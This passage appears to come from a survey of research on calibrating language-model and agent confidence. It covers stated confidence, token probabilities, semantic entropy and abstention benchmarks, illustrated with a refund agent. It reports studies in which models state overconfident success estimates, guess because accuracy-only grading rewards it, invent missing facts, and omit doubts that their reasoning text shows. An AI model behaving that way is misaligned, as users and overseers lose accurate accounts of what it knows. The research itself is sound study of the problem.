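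Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that scored worse than the random guesser, yet its confidence scores were informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence scores were no more useful than a constant, and a constant would have been much more useful than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right, so the two tie on the Brier score.

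Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 did better at standard or high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) than at low effort (0.141). Newer models were not always better. Flash-Lite came out after the Gemini 2.5 models but had the worst score of all.

The best models also did well on the unknowable questions, where their confidence usually dropped to about 25%. They guessed right more often than that, so they were underconfident. But the instructions had told them that 25 means a random guess, and the result might be different if the instructions didn't give a number for guessing. The choice of categories also makes it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones, because a model can often do this by recognising which questions are arithmetic and which are about a kiosk. An agent handling refunds, however, has to tell apart cases that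 look alike.

Small models do worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues collected ten responses per question from three small open models on a large set of maths questions. The models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

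### Agents that predict their own success

An agent's user needs to know whether the whole task will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents predict this, using 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent must change several files of a real software project. One agent worked on each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. The second agent could read the project's files but not run any code. In one version it saw only the task, and in another it also saw the finished patch (the first agent's changes to the files). In a third version it saw the patch and was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

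| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

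Every average estimate in the table is far above the true rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. Some of this overconfidence probably reflects the difficulty of the tasks. The hard-easy effect suggests that the same agents would overestimate less on routine work.

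A separate problem is that none of the AUROC figures is above 0.64, when 0.50 would be no better than chance. AUROC was slightly lower for all three models when they saw the finished patch, though with 100 tasks none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and draws attention away from the difficulty of the task.

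One of the paper's examples of missing evidence is a task to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success. It said the biggest risk was getting the exact name of a setting in the underlying Chromium software right, with no reference to check it against. After seeing the patch, the agent raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. The agent's second assessment, as quoted in the paper, no longer mentions the unverified name.

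The researchers also asked for estimates partway through each task. The agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, but by about the same amount whether they eventually succeeded or failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 17%, below its true success rate of 27%. Agents can therefore be underconfident too, and these lower estimates were no better at identifying the failures (AUROC 0.52).

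Looking for bugs helped with both Claude and GPT-5.2 Codex, but in different ways. In one case, an agent had added a line of code to a library catalogue so that it would fetch an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer was 85% confident in the patch. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the results, and was only 25% confident in the patch, which did fail. With Claude, this kind of review lowered the average estimate by 16 points for failed tasks and 8 points for successful ones, which suggests that it found real faults, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). With GPT-5.2 Codex, estimates fell by 12 points for failures and 11 for successes. This improved calibration because the estimates started too high, and subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have done the same. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared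 with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

### Why confidence in each step says little about the task

Suppose an agent gives a confidence score for each step of a task and is right 95% of the time at each one. If a task has twenty steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, the agent's chance of completing it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An agent that looks reliable at each step would fail nearly two of these tasks in three. To complete 95% of them, it would have to be right about 99.7% of the time at each step.

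If errors at different steps are not independent, a task with twenty steps that are each right 95% of the time can succeed at any rate from 0 to 95%. If all the errors occur in the same 5% of tasks, the other 95% succeed. If every task contains exactly one error and the errors are spread evenly across the steps, no task succeeds, though each step is still wrong only 5% of the time (20 × 5% = 100%).

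The steps in a real task depend on each other because each one uses what earlier steps returned. In the thesis proposal *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, Mao (2026) argues that a wrong action can make an agent look more certain later, because the tool returns a misleading result that the agent then builds on. For example, the refund agent might mistype the order number and receive a clean delivery record from the carrier's system for somebody else's parcel. It would then read the record correctly, apply the policy correctly and refuse the refund. Each later step would follow from the log and deserve a high score if judged by itself, but the decision would be about the wrong parcel. Mao presents this effect as a reason to track confidence across a whole task, but has not yet measured how often it happens.

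Dependence between steps can also help, because an agent may notice and correct a mistake when a tool returns an error message or a test fails. An agent that repairs half of its errors this way has an effective error rate of 2.5% per step and would complete about 60% (0.975²⁰) of its twenty-step tasks. Multiplying the scores can therefore give a figure that is too low or too high, depending on whether the environment exposes or hides mistakes.

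### Imitating human certainty

Michael and colleagues found one sign that models imitate the way people express confidence. People tend to round their probabilities, and on LifeEval the models without extended reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models.

Xia and colleagues looked for the source of stated confidence in the training data, using models whose developers had published that data. For each test question, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the number given. They estimated each document's influence on the model by checking whether training on it would push the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the test exchange. They then paired every document about the subject with every document about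 confidence, and divided the number of pairs in which the subject document had more influence by the number in which the confidence document did.

The ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, so documents that merely talked about confidence usually had more influence than documents about the subject. For the smaller OLMo2-7B it was 1.42, so documents about the subject usually had more influence. The ratios barely changed when Xia and colleagues removed the stated number from the exchange. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the method reveals little about why a model wrote 95% instead of 60%.

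Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because a model that only copied human phrases would not reach a correlation of 0.94 with the life tables. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside models, in a form almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Some of the error may therefore come from how a model converts that information into a stated number.

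### Preference training

People who rate responses may prefer the ones that sound sure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces models' overconfident language to human raters' bias against uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of this research, describes a study of reward models, which learn from human ratings and then score a language model's responses during training. The reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged ones negative scores.

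That is good evidence about words such as "perhaps", but the evidence about percentages is mixed. The same review cites a 2023 finding that stated numerical confidence became better calibrated after preference training, but token probabilities became worse calibrated. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies internal circuits that inflate stated confidence, and cites later work in which preference training made stated overconfidence worse. The paper examined only instruction-tuned models, and recommends comparing the same model before and after each stage of training.

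### Grading that rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking a model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that a model's initial training on text makes such errors likely even if the text contains no mistakes, because an isolated fact follows no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only this initial training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

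Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The model should then answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, or more than 75% sure if it is three.

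Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that the great majority of popular tests give no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. However, o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in every model but also reduced right ones, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject it.

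These results show that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. They also concern whether a model answers at all, not the confidence it states. A test that marks only the answer ignores stated confidence, so a model could guess and state 20% confidence without losing points. This kind of grading therefore explains the refund agent's decision better than it explains the agent's stated 95% confidence. When the delivery record is missing, the agent might earn a point by approving or refusing the refund, but it can't earn one by reporting that the record is missing.

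## Are token probabilities or agreement between samples better guides?

A developer who distrusts the confidence percentage a model writes out can instead calculate a score from the model's token probabilities or from how much its repeated answers to the same question agree.

### From logits to a score

Before it produces a token, a language model calculates a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

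Suppose somebody asks the shop's agent which day the carrier delivered a parcel. The agent has written "It was", and we assume for simplicity that only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 20.09 | 84.4% |
| Tuesday | 1 | 2.72 | 11.4% |
| Wednesday | 0 | 1.00 | 4.2% |

Only the differences between logits affect the result, so logits of 13, 11 and 10 would give the same three probabilities.

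Suppose also that "It" had a probability of 50% and "was" had 80%. There are several ways to score the answer "It was Monday":

- Sequence probability multiplies the token probabilities: 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.844 = 0.34.
- Length-normalised probability corrects for the fact that every extra token lowers the product. It averages the logarithms of the token probabilities and converts the average back. For three tokens, this is the cube root of the product, or 0.70.
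- Token entropy is the entropy of the probabilities at one position. For the day it is 0.76 bits, while three equally likely days would give 1.58 bits.
- P(True) comes from a second question. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and reads off the probability of "A".

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that length normalisation works fairly well in practice but has little theoretical justification. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. When they asked the second question without examples, the probability of "A" usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. It improved when they included solved examples, and for short answers it improved again when they showed the model several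 of its other attempts at the question. Models were also better at judging answers from smaller models than their own.

### Likely wording and likely truth

The sequence probability is only 0.34 in large part because the agent could have started with "The" or "Monday" instead of "It", a choice of wording that has nothing to do with the parcel. Even the 84% for "Monday" is the probability that the model writes that word after this prompt, not the probability that the parcel arrived on Monday. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026), which both present methods for training models to report better confidence, give this difference as a reason not to rely on token probabilities.

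The probability a model gives an answer can be lower or higher than the probability that the answer is correct. A model asked to name any town in France might spread its probability over hundreds of names, all of them correct. If the prompt contains a carrier record that wrongly gives Monday as the delivery date, the model might write "Monday" with a probability of 99%.

Each token's probability also depends on everything the model has written so far. If a reasoning model has just written a page arguing for Monday, "Monday" is a very likely last word, even if the argument contains a mistake.

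### Grouping answers by meaning

A model divides its probability for an answer among the different ways of wording it. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The model could be certain of the answer and still give each wording a low probability.

Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by measuring entropy over meanings. They sample ten answers to a question and have another language model compare them. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, or its share of the ten answers if the token probabilities are unavailable. They call the entropy of these group probabilities semantic entropy.

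Here are ten invented answers to the question about the parcel:

| Meaning | Wordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | "Monday" (3 times), "It was Monday" (twice), "On Monday", "The carrier delivered it on Monday" | 0.7 |
| Tuesday | "Tuesday", "It was Tuesday" | 0.2 |
| Wednesday | "Wednesday" | 0.1 |

The semantic entropy is −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.16 bits. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 2.65 bits. If all ten answers had been Monday, each worded differently, the semantic entropy would have been zero, but the entropy of the wordings would have been 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers.

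Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and simple maths. The table gives averages over the thirty combinations of model and question set.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

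Counting the answers in each group worked about as well as adding up their probabilities. The researchers removed the passages containing the answers that came with some question sets, because the models made too few mistakes when they could read them. The results therefore show how well semantic entropy detects errors when a model answers from what it learned in training, but they don't cover agents that work from records.

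The grouping can also go wrong. A model asked when a television service launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. Whether the difference matters depends on the purpose, and an exact date would matter for a refund policy with a 14-day limit.

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation because each question needs about ten answers and a series of comparisons. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates it with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by training a simple classifier to predict semantic uncertainty from the model's internal state.

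### How training changes the probabilities

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that models of the time were poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave to candidate answers were often far from the share that were right. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The largest were well calibrated when the question listed the options and the model answered with a letter, which removes the problem of paraphrases. Calibration was much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Comparing listed options seems to be easier than judging whether any of them is right.

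Most of these were base models, which have had only the initial training on text. That training penalises a model more when it gave the actual next token a lower probability, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Preference training instead favours answers that raters like, so it can push the probability of a well-liked answer towards 100% even if that answer has only a 60% chance of being right.

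*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows that GPT-4 was highly calibrated after its initial training and much less so after the later stages, when tested on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar loss of calibration in their own preference-trained models, though dividing all the logits by 2.5 before the softmax largely corrected it on three tests.

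OpenAI's comparison doesn't show which of the later training stages made calibration worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests this by comparing three versions of one seven-billion-parameter model, measuring calibration over the meanings of answers. The base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were both better calibrated than a third version that had also had preference training, and the third was significantly miscalibrated. The study also found that base models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, so good calibration doesn't require a large model.

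Preference training makes token probabilities less reliable, but the extent varies between models, and models from the same developer can differ greatly. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

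Developers train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers in maths and code. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* describes these models as systematically overconfident. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found a more complicated pattern. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model in three ways on the same maths problems. One version imitated worked solutions from a larger model, another received rewards for correct final answers, and the third wrote its own solutions while the larger model corrected them token by token.

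Their confidence score rises as the model's probability concentrates on fewer tokens. They first measured this score before the model had written anything, and checked whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. They then sampled many solutions to each problem and compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among only the most confident 10% of solutions.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Problems solved, majority vote | Problems solved, most confident 10% |
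|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitated solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Corrected token by token | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The rewarded model's confidence before reasoning had an AUROC of 0.320, meaning it tended to be higher on problems the model went on to fail. Filtering solutions by confidence after reasoning helped pick out this model's good solutions but made the other two trained versions perform worse. About half of the rewarded model's improvement came from one competition with only 30 problems, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

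Li and colleagues also found that the score's usefulness depends on where in the reasoning they measure it. The rewarded model's confidence became informative only after the model had settled on an approach. In the model corrected token by token, confidence was useful early on, but later it could be higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. Averaging over the whole text obscures these differences. Developers who want to use token probabilities therefore have to test them on the same model and at the same point in the reasoning as the agent will use them. Results from one small model solving maths problems don't show how informative the probabilities would be for a refund decision.

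### Compared with asking the model

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to collect and don't depend on how a model has learned to talk about confidence. They are most likely to be a better guide than verbalised confidence when a base model chooses from a list of options. After preference training, verbalised confidence can be the better guide, as Tian and colleagues found in 2023.

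Token probabilities can also give many answers the same score, much as models asked to state their confidence tend to give a few round numbers such as 90% or 95%. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1 on 45.7% of the MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%, so the score can't rank the answers within those groups.

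A developer also needs access to the probabilities. OpenAI did not provide them for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but had started to by the time their paper was published in 2024. If a provider withholds them, a developer can run the answer through a separate open model and use that model's probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, and that the two models' knowledge may differ.

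Agreement between samples can be measured from the text of the answers alone. Farquhar and colleagues tested this text-only approach on GPT-4, asking it for biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They broke the biographies into 150 factual claims and marked each one true or false by hand. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Disagreement among these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

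This is close to a comparison with verbalised confidence, although the researchers asked the model for a verdict instead of a percentage. It suggests that sampling works better for obscure facts that a model must recall from training, because a model that invents a birthplace will often invent a different one when asked again. The best models' stated confidence is now much more accurate than GPT-4's was in 2023, so sampling's advantage may have shrunk.

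Sampling is harder with agents. Ten runs of a long task cost about ten times as much as one, and the developer has to stop each run before it does anything irreversible, or the shop could pay the same refund ten times.

### Confident answers from false passages

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) deliberately gave models false information, which none of the experiments described so far did. They took 3,000 questions from two standard collections and had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible passages that pointed to wrong answers. Three open models (Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with a correct passage and 15 times with a false one.

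The researchers measured uncertainty from the raw logits, which they treated as amounts of evidence. They took the K highest logits at each token and calculated K / (sum of those logits + K). This has the same form as the uncommitted share in subjective logic, with logits in place of observations. In the parcel example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give 3/7, or 0.43, while 13, 11 and 10 give 3/37, or 0.08. The token probabilities are the same in both cases, so this measure can detect differences in the size of the logits that the probabilities leave out. It is less clear that these differences reflect evidence, because the initial training depends only on the probabilities, which stay the same if every logit rises by ten.

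Correct passages made the models more accurate and less uncertain. When the passage was false, almost none of the 15 answers were right for most questions. The most revealing questions were those that a model usually got right with no passage and usually got wrong with a false one. On these, the passage conflicted with what the model had learned in training, so its uncertainty should ideally have risen. Instead, uncertainty fell, or at least concentrated at low values, in all three models. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, did somewhat better because its uncertainty stayed about the same, but that still would not have alerted anyone to a problem.

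Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a question about who is president of the United States. With no passage, Qwen2.5-7B's most likely first token was "Joe", with a logit of 30.6. With a passage in which "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it was "Ol", the start of "Oliver", with a logit of 45.3. Among the five tokens that the example lists in each case, the top token's probability also rose, from about 98% without the passage to more than 99.99% with it.

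This result has two limitations. Zhou and colleagues plotted an average over the most confident tokens in each answer, which could have hidden doubt about one crucial word. The prompt also told the models to answer only with facts from the sources, so a model that repeated a false passage was following its instructions, and its high confidence was reasonable as a measure of what the passage said. But developers commonly give such instructions to systems that answer from documents (this prompt was adapted from Microsoft's documentation for building them), and users will read the score as a measure of how likely the answer is to be true.

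Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a model's hidden states, the numbers it calculates internally for each token, contain better information. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the hidden states whether an answer was right. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models, calculated from the published figures. The probe in the last row combines the hidden states of several tokens.

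| Score | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | TriviaQA | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.578 | 0.785 | 0.692 |
| P(True) | 0.555 | 0.680 | 0.693 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.743 | 0.790 | 0.773 |

The probe was barely better than token probabilities on trivia but much better on common misconceptions, where a model can give a popular wrong answer a high probability. The comparison favours the probe a little, because the researchers tried several ways of combining tokens and reported the best. A probe also needs access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. More importantly for agents, these tests seem to have included no false passages, so they don't show that a probe would have caught the errors the logits missed.

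### Samples that share a mistake

Sampling would probably not have caught those errors either. Each false passage pointed to a particular wrong answer, and the model usually got nearly all 15 attempts wrong. If those attempts repeated the passage's claim, their semantic entropy would have been close to zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, but doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. A misconception learned in training has the same effect as a false passage, because every sample comes from the same parameters.

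Repeated samples can correct for chance in how a model reads a delivery log, but not for mistakes in the log, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. If eleven independent witnesses are each right 70% of the time about whether the carrier delivered a parcel, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. But if the witnesses all repeat the entry in the same log, and the log is right 70% of the time, they will always agree and be right 70% of the time, however many of them there are.

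*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out that semantic entropy depends only on the model's own distribution of outputs. Token probabilities, P(True) and probes of hidden states also come from the same model and the same text, so none of them can show that the shop has changed its refund policy. Agreement between runs can provide evidence about a source only if some of the runs use a different source, such as the warehouse log instead of the carrier's.

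## Do models notice when the evidence they need is missing?

An agent with incomplete evidence can ask the user, search for the missing fact, or decline to answer. The right response depends on what is missing:

- The request is underspecified. A customer writes "Please refund the shoes", but she bought two pairs. The agent should ask which pair she means, because no record contains the answer.
- A fact is absent, but the agent could fetch it. The customer says her parcel never came, and the agent hasn't looked at the carrier's delivery record. It should query the carrier, if the answer is worth the cost of the query.
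- Nobody can answer the question yet. The customer asks whether the replacement will get lost too. The agent should decline to predict, or give her the carrier's usual loss rate.

An agent can notice that evidence is missing and still respond in the wrong way, for example by searching the web for something that hasn't happened yet. Most tests don't detect this mistake because they only check whether the model avoided answering directly.

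### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. Some are underspecified, lack a necessary fact or have no known answer. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. In one example, a dog's owner states the prescribed dose of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers also made maths problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

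A reply counted as abstaining if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what made the question unanswerable. A small language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. The Llama 3.1 models, for example, had almost the same average recall at 8 billion parameters as at 405 billion.

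Kirichenko and colleagues found that two open reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had made them, and did worse even on maths and science. The researchers had expected reasoning models to do better, since working through a problem should reveal that a fact is missing. Instead, the reasoning models often invented the missing information. When one of them had more room to reason, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained as often or less often on the unanswerable ones. Results were mixed for OpenAI's o1, the only commercial reasoning model in this part of the study.

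The likely cause is training that rewards correct final answers. When the researchers compared a series of models stage by stage, abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that grading by accuracy encourages guessing. But abstention on questions with missing facts had already dropped sharply at an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate example responses. The researchers suspect that few of those examples involved missing facts.

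The reasoning text often mentioned doubts that the final answer left out. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes the same pattern in DeepSeek-Reasoner, even when the instructions set a penalty for wrong answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but don't tell the user. In these cases, the model detects the gap but doesn't act on it. That may be why, in AbstentionBench, a prompt describing when a model shouldn't answer increased abstention without many more needless refusals.

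### Results for newer models

AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, but later models still have the problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models 6,069 pairs, each with an image and an instruction that a robot shouldn't simply carry out. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2% to 39.0%. The six models noticed 41.3% of instructions that referred to an object missing from the scene, but only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects. In the refund case, they would be more likely to notice an order number that doesn't exist than a request that could refer to either of a customer's two pairs of shoes. More reasoning effort again reduced abstention, this time in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models.

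*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model on questions with images. No set-up closed half the gap to expert-level abstention, but the researchers estimated the expert level rather than measuring it.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), the closest test to the refund agent's situation, gives agents with tools two versions of each task, one in which they should act and one in which they should hold back. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, passing 59.5% of the pairs, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, GPT-5.4 48.7% and the older GPT-4o 33.0%. An agent can also fail a pair because it can't do the task at all. Among the pairs where Claude Opus 4.7 completed the version that called for action, it held back correctly in 77.6% of the other versions, compared with 65.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini matched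 Claude's overall score because it completed more of the versions that called for action.

### Medical questions with something removed

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) set out to test how missing clinical information affects accuracy and confidence. The study gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams but didn't remove any facts about the patients.

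In one experiment, researchers added warnings of increasing strength. The strongest said that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis and told the model to be cautious. GPT-5's accuracy was 82.8% without a warning and 83.6% with the strongest one, and its average stated confidence fell only from 80.9% to 79.8%. There was little reason for confidence to fall, because the questions were as complete as before and the models answered them about as well. The researchers, however, interpret the result as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

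In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the correct answer option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table leaves out LLaMA-3 because its published figures contradict one another.

| | Accuracy, original options | Confidence, original options | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 81% | 19.2% | 69% |
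| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 91% | 38.2% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90% | 36.8% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 99% | 23.8% | 100% |

GPT-5 abstained least of these four models, but its confidence fell most. It was wrong with more than 80% confidence on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. A clinic that ignored answers given with 80% confidence or less would have filtered out about three-quarters of GPT-5's wrong answers and three-tenths of GPT-4o's. But GPT-5's average confidence was only 81% on the original questions, so the same rule would probably have filtered out many of its right answers too.

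The replacement option also makes the results hard to interpret. The questions still included all the facts about the patient, so a model could work out the right diagnosis, see that it wasn't listed, and reasonably doubt that the information was insufficient. "None of these" would have been a more accurate option. The study therefore shows that models tend to pick a listed diagnosis when all of them are wrong, but we can't infer much from it about patients with incomplete records.

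In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations, then checked whether four recent models acknowledged the gap, qualified their advice or asked a question. He didn't measure confidence as a number. Four language models judged the replies, and he compared their verdicts on 50 replies with those of three doctors, including himself. On average, the language models found 24% of the replies too definite, while the doctors, by majority verdict, found 46% too definite. The two independent doctors also disagreed with each other, with one finding 48% too definite and the other 30%.

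Deleting text doesn't always remove necessary evidence. Afrasyab checked the 33 shortened messages that prompted those replies and found that 14 were still answerable. Most of the cuts also fell in the middle of a word, which makes it obvious that something is missing, whereas a real patient who forgets to mention a drug allergy leaves no such clue.

### Separate numbers for the request and the action

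A single confidence score can be low because the request is vague or because the task is hard. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent separately rate, at every step, its confidence that the next action will help complete the task and its uncertainty about the request. On the uncertainty scale, 0 means that the user specified everything, 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means that critical details are missing. The agent rates its uncertainty before it chooses an action, and must ask for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or higher.

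Matsnev tested this on 100 tasks in an online shopping simulation and 100 in a household simulation. He made half of the requests incomplete by deleting details such as a colour, or by changing "put a mug on the desk" to something like "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the original and carried on. For comparison, he also ran agents that could ask questions but reported only one confidence score.

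The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the agent's questions that it needed to ask) with recall (the share of incomplete requests it asked about). A perfect score is 1.

| | Shopping, one number | Shopping, two numbers | Household, one number | Household, two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
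| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The second number raised the score in nine of the ten comparisons. But an agent that asked about every request would have an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1), and only three of the ten scores with two numbers are clearly higher. F1 can also hide useful differences. In the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about only 48% of the incomplete requests, but 94% of its questions were necessary, so it would have bothered users much less than an agent that always asked. In the shopping tasks, GPT-OSS-120B asked about most of the complete requests and only a quarter of the incomplete ones.

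The extra instructions may have made the agents slightly worse at their tasks. Across all the models and five sets of tasks, average success fell from 28.6% with one number to 27.0% with two. Matsnev thinks the agents spent too much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete. For GPT-5.1, success fell from 32.1% to 19.2% on a set of simulated websites but rose slightly on ordinary household tasks. He ran each task only once, so chance could explain some of these differences. The confidence scores for actions were still too high in every test with GPT-5.1.

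The method also deals only with gaps in the request. If a customer clearly identifies her order and asks for a refund, the uncertainty about her request should be 0 whether or not the agent has seen the delivery record. The agent's confidence in its action would have to reflect the missing record, and that was the less reliable of the two scores.

### Evidence that looks plentiful but is empty

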